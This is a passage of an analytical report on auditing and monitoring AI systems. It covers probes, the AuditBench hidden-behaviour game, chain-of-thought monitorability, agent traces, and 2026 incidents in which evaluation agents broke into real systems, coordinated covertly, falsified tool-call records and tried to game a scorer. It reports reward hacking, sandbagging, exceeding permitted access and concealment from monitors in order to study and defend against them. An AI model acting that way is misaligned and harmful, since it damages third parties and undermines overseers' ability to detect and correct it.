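This gives 2.5 for the deceptive examples and −2.5 for the honest ones. A deceptive answer about health has the activations (1, 0) and scores −1.5, so the probe passes it. An honest answer about money has (0, 2) and scores 1.5, so the probe flags it. The probe mostly detects money, because the money activation differed more between the two groups. Extra examples from the same collection would have had the same bias, so they wouldn't have revealed the mistake. The tester needs examples in which topic, style and language vary independently of deception.

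Another problem is the number of activations, which may be 8,000 in one layer of a large model. With 1,000 examples, a linear probe can almost always separate the two groups perfectly, even if the tester assigned the labels by tossing a coin. Perfect accuracy on the training examples is therefore no evidence that the model represents the property.

The classifiers that Reese and colleagues trained to detect active backdoors were also probes. They scored lower when the unwanted text did not always come right after the trigger.

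Even an accurate probe shows only that the activations contain some information, which the model may not use. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who worries that a model panders to users' political views. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, this would be stronger evidence against pandering than any number of acceptable answers. But a capable language model will nearly always represent something the user has just told it, so the test will rarely produce this evidence, and finding the information wouldn't show that the model panders. A linear probe might also miss information that the model stores in a form a weighted sum can't detect.

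To find out whether the model uses the information, the tester can change the activations and see whether the answer changes. In this method, called *steering*, the tester adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to a layer's activations while the model writes. One way to get the vector is to subtract the activations for one set of examples from those for a contrasting set, such as dishonest answers from honest ones.

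### Searching for hidden behaviours

In an *auditing game*, researchers plant a behaviour in a model, and testers who don't know what it is try to identify it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites two such games from 2025. In Marks and colleagues' game, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit flaws in how its answers were scored. In Taylor and colleagues' game, black-box access was not enough to identify models that were *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) says it evaluated ten detection methods in its auditing game for sandbagging.

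Games with human testers are hard to repeat, because the testers know the answer afterwards. Four teams are also too few to measure how much each kind of access helps. AuditBench replaces the testers with a language model agent, which can start again without remembering earlier attempts.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's language model, to each show one of 14 behaviours. One version always flatters the user, for example, and another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy. A third writes code that contains the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. The researchers taught each behaviour in two ways, using either 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or 40,000 invented documents reporting that evaluators had observed it in this model.

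The models often revealed their planted behaviours when asked, so the researchers used two methods to train them not to. The milder method trained the models on answers that revealed nothing, and the stricter one also penalised answers that revealed the behaviour. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing disclosure gave 56 models.

The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5 and could always chat with the model under test. In most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it listed ten guesses, and a judge model counted the attempt as a success if any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each tool. Three of the tools gave it more control over the model's text:

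- *Prefilling* lets the agent write the first words of the model's answer.
- *User sampling* makes the model write the user's next message instead of its own.
- *Text completion* removes the chat format and has the model continue a piece of raw text.

Each came in two versions. In one, the agent wrote every prompt itself, and in the other, a second model generated many varied prompts and returned all the results.

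| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| User sampling with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without generated prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

Honesty steering was one of five tools that used the model's activations. Another tool steered the model with a vector derived from opening words that tended to produce confessions. *Sparse autoencoders* break activations into features that people can often describe, such as "AI regulation". The *logit lens* shows which words the model would predict if it stopped at an earlier layer. *Activation oracles* are language models trained to describe another model's activations.

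These tools helped on some models and hurt on others. On models trained with documents and the milder protection against confessions, internal tools raised the agent's success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. On models trained with demonstrations and the same protection, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models with the stricter protection, internal tools lowered the rate by an average of 3.5 points after training on documents and 3.8 points after training on demonstrations. For models that combined demonstrations with the stricter protection, the best tool of any kind improved on ordinary chat by only 2.1 points.

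Some models expressed scepticism about AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. On the easiest version of the model, the agent identified this behaviour in one of 16 attempts with ordinary chat. Internal tools raised the number of successes to 8 with features from a sparse autoencoder, which pointed the agent towards regulation, and to 14 with an activation oracle. Two of the black-box tools did slightly better, with 15 each.

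None of the internal tools helped with another behaviour, in which the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. When made to write the user's messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. This led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies, and the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

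An extra tool can make a tester worse by wasting its time, even though in principle the tester could ignore it. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have, and the agent investigated those faults. When the agent read Petri's summaries, it questioned the model about a third as often as it did without them. The agent also missed good evidence. For the model that wrote test answers into its code, the sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code.

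The black-box tools' lead doesn't show that internal access is unnecessary. The three best tools used a second model to generate varied prompts, while three of the five internal tools used the same 50 general questions each time. The agent also ran on a fairly small model, and a more capable one might make better use of the internal evidence. The scoring was also generous, because an auditor who reports ten suspicions, nine of them wrong, still has a lot of work to do.

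The researchers also warn that planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that emerge naturally, because narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in a model. In work they cite by Minder and colleagues (2025), an agent that compared activations from before and after fine-tuning identified the subject of the fine-tuning much more accurately than agents that only asked questions. None of AuditBench's internal tools compared the model with an earlier version, but Khilar's detector and Sun and colleagues' method both rely on one. A copy of the model from before fine-tuning may be more useful for finding what fine-tuning added than a better view of the finished model.

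The most successful tools in AuditBench also needed control over the exact text the model received, which ordinary chat users don't have. The experiment can't show how much this control contributed, because no condition had a second model simply generate varied questions for ordinary chat. Petri came closest, but its questions mostly concerned high-stakes sabotage.

### Getting the same answer twice

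Testers also need control over which model they are testing. If a company updates a model between two tests, a tester can't tell whether a failure disappeared because someone fixed it or because the answers always varied. Published comparisons have the same problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) says that its scores for earlier models may come from later versions than those OpenAI tested at launch, and so may differ from the scores published then. A fixed version that testers can return to would remove this uncertainty.

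Even a fixed version of a model can give different answers to the same request. Testers can remove the deliberate randomness by setting the *temperature* to zero, which makes the program always choose the most probable token. The answers from most services still vary.

The usual explanation starts with rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of a calculation can change its result. For example, 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1, but (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the computer rounds away the 0.1 in the first sum. Graphics processors do many calculations at once, and many people assumed that the order in which they finished varied from run to run.

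In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* showed that this wasn't the main cause. A graphics processor multiplied the same two large tables of numbers 1,000 times and gave exactly the same result every time. Willison (2025) quotes the post's explanation that the load on the server varies. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which it adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this can change which one the program picks, and therefore the rest of the answer. The answer to a tester's request can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

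The solution is to write the calculations so that their order doesn't depend on the batch size. A summary on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that 1,000 runs of one request produced 80 different answers with the standard software and only one with the new version. In one test, the new version took 42 seconds instead of 26. That delay matters little to a tester tracing a fault, though it would matter a lot to a company serving millions of users.

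*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that, like batch size, the number and type of graphics processors affected models' answers. The effect was strongest in models that write out their reasoning before answering, because a small early difference can change all the reasoning that follows. Testers who want to reproduce a failure therefore have to record the hardware as well as the model and the prompt.

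Repeatable answers make a failure easier to diagnose, but they don't show how often users will encounter it. A model might give a harmful answer to a certain request 2% of the time at its normal temperature. At temperature zero it gives the same answer every time, so testers would probably see only a harmless one. To estimate the failure rate, they have to sample many answers at the temperature people use. If the software lets them fix the *seed*, the number that determines the random choices, they can also reproduce any failure they find.

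### Switching safeguards off

Companies often protect a model with several layers, such as training it to refuse harmful requests and running a classifier that blocks harmful requests or answers. A tester who can only test the layers together may not notice when one of them gets worse.

Suppose a model complies with 10% of harmful requests and the classifier blocks 95% of the resulting answers, so 0.5% of harmful requests lead to a harmful answer that reaches the user. If an update doubles the model's compliance rate to 20%, that figure rises to 1%. In a test of 200 harmful requests, the expected number of harmful answers that reach the user rises from one to two, which a tester could easily attribute to chance. With the classifier off, it rises from 20 to 40. Something similar happened at Anthropic in 2025, when engineers removed a workaround for one problem and exposed a compiler bug that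 the workaround had hidden.

OpenAI follows this approach in its safety tests. The system card for GPT-6 Astra explains that its tests with challenging prompts ran without system-level safeguards, and that its jailbreak tests measured "one layer of robustness" in a larger system. Those results don't measure the risk to users. Multiplying the layers' failure rates would give that risk only if the layers failed independently, but a request worded to fool the model might also fool the classifier. Testers therefore also have to test the complete system.

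AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra before its release show how a model can behave when a safeguard is off. The model worked on a simulated security test with the classifiers that normally block harmful cyber activity disabled. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the model completed an attack on simulated software outside the scope of the test in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. After AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only certain local parts of the environment were in scope, GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed such attacks.

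These figures come from tests without a safeguard that OpenAI designed to block this behaviour, so they don't predict how often it would happen in normal use. They count completed attacks, so part of the difference between the models may reflect skill instead of willingness. The test may also have influenced the result. GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before an attack, and an automatic reply left the decision to the model, which sometimes treated this as approval. The main limitation, according to AISI, is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently.

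The two newer models ranked the other way round in OpenAI's tests. In a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both results can hold because a model can behave better in everyday programming and worse in a security test. But a developer who had only the Codex result might have missed the problem AISI found.

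Testers also disable safeguards to measure what a model can do. In December 2026, AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route for an attacker. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. With safeguards on, a refusal or a blocked command could have made the newer models look as incapable as the older one.

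Even when testers control the model, a mistake in the test environment can distort the results. A wrong network setting gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended by letting them reach internal systems it had meant to protect. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists other conditions that made the task easier than a real attack. For example, no security team was watching, and one of Windows' built-in protections was off because it didn't work well in the simulation.

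Switching off safeguards can also make a test dangerous. In an earlier evaluation, AISI gave agents live internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. AISI reports that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, across 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its cyber classifiers disabled, took two. OpenAI says the agents were not explicitly told how they could and couldn't use the internet, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause. AISI ran all the Zero Energy tests with the internet off.

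## Reasoning text and action records

A tester who can't see a model's activations may still be able to read its reasoning. Many language models now write a *chain of thought*, text in which they reason before they answer or act. An agent can also leave a *trace*, a time-ordered record of its inputs, tool calls, results and changes to its surroundings. Both can reveal failures that testers didn't anticipate, because they cover the whole run, not just the result a test checks.

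### Why reasoning can reveal what an answer hides

Suppose a model is asked to correct a program but instead writes code that simply returns the expected test results. In its final message, it truthfully reports that all the tests pass, but its reasoning might be more informative. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives "Let's hack" as an example of what models write when they exploit a flaw in their scoring.

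Models learn to reason at length through *reinforcement learning*, in which a training program scores the model's attempts and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. If the program scores only the final answer, the model may lose points for admitting to cheating in its answer but not in its reasoning. Training then shapes the reasoning only through the answers it leads to. Korbak and colleagues compare such reasoning to activations, which can also contain information that the model has learned to keep out of its answers.

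They give two reasons why a monitor, a program that reads the reasoning and flags suspicious runs, might work. The first is that models need to write out their reasoning on hard tasks. In a Transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, information moves from earlier layers to later ones, so a result from the last layer can return to the first only if the model writes it as a token and reads it back. If each of 100 layers performed one step of a calculation, a problem with 1,000 dependent steps would have to pass through the text at least nine times. The second reason is that people can usually understand this text, because models learn to write from human language.

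The other reason is that models often tend to write down their reasoning even when they do not need to. A monitor can use that reasoning, but the tendency could disappear if training changes, for instance if developers start to penalise long reasoning.

Neither reason guarantees that a model will write down the important part of its reasoning. A model could write out the difficult, harmless part of a task and work out the harmful part in its activations. Some harmful actions, such as deleting a file, need little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues therefore say that when a task doesn't require written reasoning, monitoring can detect some misbehaviour but isn't strong evidence of safety.

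### Measuring monitorability

*Monitorability* is how well a monitor can infer what a model did from its chain of thought. According to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI measures it with tests that Guan and colleagues published in 2025. In these tests, the model performs a task, a second model answers a question about what the first model did, and a grader supplies the right answer.

| Type of test | What the monitor has to determine | Example |
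|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Whether a change to the model's input influenced its answer | The tester adds a hint |
| Process | Which steps the model took | Only certain theorems can solve a mathematics problem |
| Outcome property | Whether the model's output has a particular property | The model's code exploits a flaw in the scoring |

OpenAI summarises the results with a score called g-mean². *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which uses the same tests, defines g-mean as the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity, so its square is their product:

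g-mean² = sensitivity × specificity

A monitor that flags every run scores 0, because its specificity is zero. One that flags runs at random half the time scores 0.25, and a perfect monitor scores 1.

The score weights the two kinds of error equally, although they may not matter equally in practice. A monitor with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.80 scores the same as one with the two figures reversed. But if 100 of 10,000 runs are failures, the first monitor catches 98 of them and raises 1,980 false alarms, while the second catches 80 and raises 198. A company choosing a monitor would need to see both its sensitivity and its specificity.

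Intervention tests have an additional difficulty. If a tester gives a model a hint and it answers correctly, it might have done so anyway, and its reasoning then has no influence to reveal. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses a score that allows for this:

monitorability score = share of successful runs with the hint that the monitor attributes to it ÷ smallest share of those successes that the hint must have caused

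The score is capped at 1. Suppose a model solves a problem in 30% of runs without the hint and 80% with it. The hint must have caused at least 50 of every 80 successes, or 62.5%. If the monitor attributes half of the successes to the hint, the score is 0.5 ÷ 0.625 = 0.8. The formula doesn't penalize false alarms, so a monitor that attributed every success to the hint would get a perfect score.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025), from Google DeepMind, proposes a method that takes less work. A language model rates how legible the written reasoning is and how much of the reasoning behind the answer it includes. Developers can use these ratings to track changes between models without building special tasks. A clear and complete but false explanation could still get good ratings, so they can't replace tests of whether changing the input changes the answer.

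OpenAI tested monitors given only the reasoning, only the actions and final output, or everything. Monitors with access to the reasoning did substantially better than those without it. They also generally did better when the chain of thought was longer.

### Reasoning that leaves out the cause

Reasoning is *faithful* if it describes what led to the answer. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) points out that unfaithful reasoning can still be useful evidence. For example, if a model mentions having seen the answer key, a monitor can flag the run even if the rest of the explanation is invented.

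Reasoning that leaves out the real influence is more of a problem. OpenAI found this in Patient Opinion, a test on health questions. The intervention changed how often GPT-6 Astra gave particular answers, but the reasoning presented what looked like an independent case for each answer. The influence appeared only when OpenAI compared many runs with the intervention to many without it, much as a metamorphic test compares the outputs from related inputs.

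The wording can also make a failure harder to recognise. In programming tasks that had no legitimate solution, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol more openly called its own a way around the restriction. OpenAI says that Astra's wording isn't necessarily deliberate concealment. A monitor has to recognise the workaround from a vaguer description whether or not the vagueness is deliberate.

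### Keeping graders from seeing the reasoning

If a training program penalises reasoning that mentions cheating, a model can avoid the penalty either by no longer cheating or by cheating without mentioning it. The program may be unable to distinguish the two. Some developers therefore hide the chain of thought from the program, person or other model that scores the model during training.

Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove all the pressure on it. Korbak and colleagues describe three indirect routes:

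- The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training the answers to look good may also change how the reasoning looks.
- People who rate answers may see the reasoning and let it affect their ratings, which a training program later learns to imitate.
- Developers may use a monitor to find training tasks that reward cheating, and then repair them. Over several training runs, the cheating that survives will tend to be the kind that the monitor misses.

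The third route will probably matter more as monitoring spreads. After its agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI extended its monitoring of reasoning to reinforcement learning and evaluations of its leading models. Monitoring a training run doesn't itself reward or punish anything, but if developers repeatedly change the training in response to what the monitor finds, its later results will probably make the models look better than they are.

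There are also reasons to let graders see the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, though far from clear, that correcting a model's reasoning directly could make the model much safer. If so, a developer might reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability. They make no recommendation about whether to show the reasoning to users. Users could report problems they notice, but a company might then come under pressure to train the reasoning to look respectable.

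### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), which it published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that the model's monitorability "has decreased relative to GPT‑5.6 Sol". The system card gives the results by what the monitor could see:

| What the monitor saw | Astra compared with Sol |
|---|---|
| Reasoning only | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller gap when the reasoning was long |
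| Actions and final output only | Higher |
| Everything | Significantly lower at most lengths |

Most of the decline in the first row occurs because Astra writes shorter chains of thought that often leave out the evidence a monitor needs, and sometimes it writes almost nothing. When OpenAI compared long chains of thought of similar length, the gap largely closed on three of the tests but remained on Patient Opinion and on a test of destructive actions.

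Part of the improvement in the second row is real, since Astra's final answers mentioned the intervention more often than Sol's did on Patient Opinion and one other test. The improvement on the other tests means little. On a test of whether the model asks for consent before acting, Astra's advantage at medium reasoning effort came mostly from two cases in which the monitor misread Sol's long reasoning.

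OpenAI also measured how well the models could control the form of their reasoning, for example by writing it entirely in lower case when a user asked. In chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI treats this as an early warning, because a model that can shape its reasoning might also be able to hide things in it. But *The First Few Tokens Matter* compared control and monitorability in 12 models and found that the relationship between the two depended on the instruction and the test.

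When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, the model sometimes succeeded, though OpenAI thinks this risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The safety overview stresses that these findings come mainly from tests that included such an instruction. That caveat doesn't apply to the table above, which comes from tests without one.

Lower monitorability also makes other safety results harder to interpret, including Astra's lower number of flags in the Codex simulation. If the monitor was less sensitive to Astra's failures than to Sol's, the true improvement would be smaller than the flag counts suggest. With invented sensitivities of 0.8 for Sol and 0.6 for Astra, half as many flags would mean two thirds as many failures. To compare the models' failure rates, OpenAI would need the monitor's real sensitivity for each model, as with any judge.

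OpenAI says it won't accept a further decline beyond a certain limit unless it finds new ways to show that its models behave well in situations it hasn't tested. Other developers may not set such a limit. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were alarmed that Astra uses a *looped Transformer*, which runs activations through the same layers several times. This lets a model do more reasoning before it has to write anything, which weakens the argument that hard tasks force it to reason in text. The experts feared that other companies would take the technique further, until people could no longer read the reasoning at all, though they weren't necessarily worried about Astra itself.

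### What a trace has to contain

A trace of a model's tool calls doesn't depend on the model describing its own behaviour, because the software around the model carries out each call and can record it.

| Part of the trace | What an investigator can't determine without it |
|---|---|
| Inputs, including text that tools return | Whether the user, the developer or an attacker prompted the action |
| Tool calls with their exact settings | What the agent tried to do, as opposed to what it reported |
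| Results | Whether the attempt succeeded |
| Identities of the account, the run and any other agent involved | Which agent acted, and on whose behalf |
| Changes of state, with old and new values | What damage the agent did and how to undo it |
| Model version and settings | Which model to test again |
| Time of each action | In what order several agents acted |

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. To prevent fraud, it has a rule that whoever changes a supplier's bank details must not pay that supplier on the same day. The agent has two accounts, one for supplier records and one for payments. A user asks it to pay an invoice from a supplier called Harlow, and the trace of run 58 contains the following entries:

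| Time | Account | Tool call | Result | Change of state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:01 | Payments | Read invoice 212 | €1,900 due, pay to account ending 4417 | None |
| 09:02 | Payments | Read Harlow's record | Bank account ending 8802 | None |
| 09:03 | Records | Update Harlow's record | Accepted | Bank account changed from 8802 to 4417 |
| 09:05 | Payments | Pay invoice 212 | Accepted | €1,900 sent to account ending 4417 |

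The agent then truthfully tells the user that it has paid the invoice. It had permission for every step, and a monitor that reviewed the calls one at a time would probably approve them all, because only the sequence breaks the rule. A program could detect this by checking whether the agent changed a supplier's details before paying that supplier in the same run.

This check works only if the trace is complete. If it recorded accounts but not runs, the change and the payment would look like the work of two different people. If it recorded that the update succeeded but not the old and new values, an investigator could see that something about Harlow had changed, but not that the money had gone to a new account.

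The trace still doesn't show why the agent changed the record. In its reasoning text, the agent might write that the record must be out of date because the invoice was more recent, which would suggest a mistake. Or it might write that it was following an instruction in a note on the invoice, which would suggest prompt injection. The company would respond differently in each case. Even if the reasoning text were missing or misleading, the trace would prove that the agent had broken the rule.

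### How long failures went unnoticed in 2026

In the summer of 2026, two companies disclosed that agents in their cybersecurity tests had broken into real systems. Their reports show which records revealed the failures and include enough dates to calculate how long the failures stayed hidden.

The first case involved Hugging Face, which hosts models and data sets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of the company's infrastructure. The company had noticed the intrusion earlier that week, when a language model that sorts its security data linked several signals. The company didn't know whose agents were responsible or which model they used. OpenAI's technical report explains that the agents were OpenAI's own, running in an evaluation that should have been isolated.

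OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of 141,006 of its own evaluation runs, where it found the second case. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them.

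| What happened | Date of action | Date noticed | Who noticed | From which records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents compromised an internal OpenAI service | From 26 June | 27 June and 5 July | OpenAI | Alerts about network activity and an outage |
| Agents broke into Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | By 16 July | Hugging Face | Security data sorted by a language model |
| OpenAI's agents were responsible for that break-in | 11 to 13 July | 20 July | OpenAI, with Hugging Face's help | An alert about unusual account activity, then stolen credentials in files the agents had stored |
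| Claude models broke into three organisations | From April | 24 July | Anthropic | Transcripts of evaluation runs |

OpenAI took nine days from the start of the break-in to connect it with its own agents, but it had seen warning signs well before that. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for each other and using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an evaluation and decided they didn't need to stop it. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the internal service. They took it offline and restricted what agents could do, and tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response didn't yet understand why the agents' messages mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this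 as a failure to act on several warnings.

These failures were observable in that OpenAI's tools detected them and its staff looked into them. But the staff lacked a good oracle. They had to decide whether the behaviour was serious enough to stop the tests, and their first answer was wrong.

By contrast, Anthropic's transcripts contained clear evidence, but nobody had looked for it. The earliest incidents date from April, so the evidence of them was 85 to 114 days old when Anthropic found it. Once Anthropic started its review, it identified all three incidents in one day. The incidents involved only six runs, about one in 23,500, so reading a random sample would almost certainly have missed them. The review succeeded because it searched specifically for evidence of internet access, so it might have missed other kinds of failure in the same transcripts.

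The affected organisations can't be relied on to notice either. Hugging Face itself detected the intrusion, but neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached had noticed anything. In one of the three incidents, Claude published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public collection of Python packages. PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then it had run on 15 real computers.

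The reasoning in the transcripts revealed a difference between two models whose actions alone would have looked much the same. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it was attacking a real system, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5, which published the package, wrote that doing so on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation. A third, unreleased model stopped after concluding that its target was real. Anthropic treats the reasoning as a record of what each model believed. This is reasonable, but a model's statement that it is in a simulation also gives it an excuse to continue, and the experience with Patient Opinion shows that such explanations can be wrong.

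OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made it after the event, when it knew what to look for. Its report also doesn't give a false alarm rate, which matters in an evaluation with tens of thousands of agents. An alert helps only if somebody acts on it, so OpenAI has adopted a rule that staff should pause the activity that triggered a serious alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

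### Reconstructing the Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face started its own reconstruction from records of the attack. Its later timeline covers about 17,600 actions, recovered from logs that the agents had left on a service for running code. Those logs showed in detail what the agents did, but investigators needed records from OpenAI to learn why.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used those records. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another research organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent to each other, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' original reasoning. They could follow a plan from one agent to the next by matching messages to the agents that had written and read them.

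They found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with each other although they were meant to be isolated, and that about 700 of these had joined the attack. METR concluded from the records that the agents seemed mainly to want to learn how the automatic scorer of a cybersecurity test worked, whereas The Decoder had reported in July that they broke in to steal the test's solutions. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to make the scorer pass them anyway. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers, but as far as METR knows, OpenAI had never built that check. An investigator with only a list of commands would have had great difficulty discovering a false belief like this.

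METR tested how complete its records were by choosing 100 messages at random and searching the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. It estimated that the agents in its collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that it had a little over 90% of all the agents' activity on the message board. This check is useful for any investigation with two independent sets of records, but its precision is limited. Even if all 100 messages had matched, up to about 3% of the relevant messages could still have come from agents missing from the collection.

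METR also describes several limits on what it could establish:

- *Scope*. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July. This excluded the earlier incidents in training and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems.
- *Publication*. OpenAI could remove non-public information and allowed METR to quote only thirty extracts of the original reasoning. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to its conclusions.
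- *Times*. The transcripts didn't give the time of each action. METR estimated the times and checked its method against 20 exact ones.
- *Gaps*. Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, and some ended early. Agents had also communicated through other channels that the collection of messages didn't cover.
- *False records*. About 7% of the transcripts contained tool calls that an agent had deliberately falsified. The cases METR found were small and obvious, but it can't rule out that agents succeeded in altering records without leaving a sign.

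The false records show that a trace is reliable only if the agent can't change it. Software that the agent doesn't control should write the record and store it somewhere the agent can't reach. Investigators can then compare it with records from other systems. If a transcript shows a harmless command but the network log shows a connection to an outside server, at least one of them is incomplete or false.

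Many transcripts were millions of tokens long, so METR had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, using about $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. These analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One agent missed a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. When one agent in the incident submitted a malicious change with a harmless-looking description, the analysis agent didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change.

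The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR saw no sign that the agents had lied, but it isn't confident that it would have noticed. An unrelated model doing part of the analysis would have reduced this risk, though it might have made some of the same mistakes. METR also couldn't run new experiments on the unreleased model that had done most of the hacking, because OpenAI had deactivated it for safety. The investigators could read what that model had written but couldn't test whether different instructions would change its behavior.

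## What a test without failures proves

Traces and reasoning text help most after something has gone wrong. Developers more often have to interpret a test in which nobody saw a failure. The system may be sound, or the test may have been unable to expose its faults, and developers can't tell which from the results alone.

### How much a clean test should change a belief

Voas argued in *A Dynamic Testing Complexity Metric* that seeing no failures means more if a program readily reveals its faults. He and his colleagues later turned this idea into a formula. If a faulty program would fail each test with probability at least h, it would pass T independent tests with probability at most (1 − h)^T. They therefore claimed a confidence of 1 − (1 − h)^T that a program that passes all T tests has no faults.

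Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, showed that this confidence is not the probability that the program is correct. In their example, 200 of 10,000 programs are perfect, and the tests are strict enough to give 95% confidence. All 200 perfect programs pass, but so do 490 (5%) of the 9,800 faulty ones. The probability that a passing program is correct is therefore 200 ÷ 690, or 0.29. They add that the formula gives equal confidence in a program written by notorious incompetents and one written by the best company in the field if both pass the same few tests.

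The missing information is how likely the program was to be correct before the tests. If that probability is p, then

P(correct | T passes) = p ÷ (p + (1 − p)(1 − h)^T)

Here h is the chance that one test exposes a faulty program. It includes oracle coverage, so it is low if testers don't recognise the failures they cause. With p = 0.5, passing 100 tests raises the probability of correctness to about 0.73 if h is 0.01. If h is 0.0001, the probability stays at about 0.50, because a faulty program would almost certainly have passed too. The tester would need about 10,000 tests to reach 0.73.

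Both p and h are hard to estimate. A developer can base p on experience with similar products and on code inspections. Estimating h is harder because it depends on faults that nobody has found. Planted faults may give a reasonable estimate for a small procedure, but faults in large systems often come from mismatches between modules, which are hard to imitate. Bertolino and Strigini concluded that nobody had a trustworthy way to measure h for the most critical software. The formula is still useful for checking an argument. Someone who claims that 100 clean tests show a system to be safe has to explain why a faulty system would have failed at least one of them.

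### Programs that fail more readily

Since a high h makes clean tests more convincing, Voas and his colleagues advised developers to design software with "a greater ability to fail, when faults do exist". Bertolino and Strigini call this dangerous because, if some faults survive the tests, a program that fails more readily will also fail more often in use.

The table shows the effect for programs that had a 10% chance of being correct before testing and have passed 1,000 tests. The figures come from Bertolino and Strigini's equations, under the assumption that testers recognise every failure and draw inputs from normal use, so a faulty program fails as often in tests as in use.

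| Chance that a faulty program fails on one input | Probability that a program which passed is correct | Expected failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 11% | 1 in 11,200 |
| 0.002 | 45% | 1 in 910 |
| 0.01 | 99.96% | 1 in 257,000 |

Moving from the first row to the second makes the program four times as likely to be correct, but it also makes failures 12 times as frequent on average. Only the much larger increase in the third row also makes the program more reliable. With more tests, or a better reason to trust the program beforehand, a smaller increase would be enough to make it more reliable.

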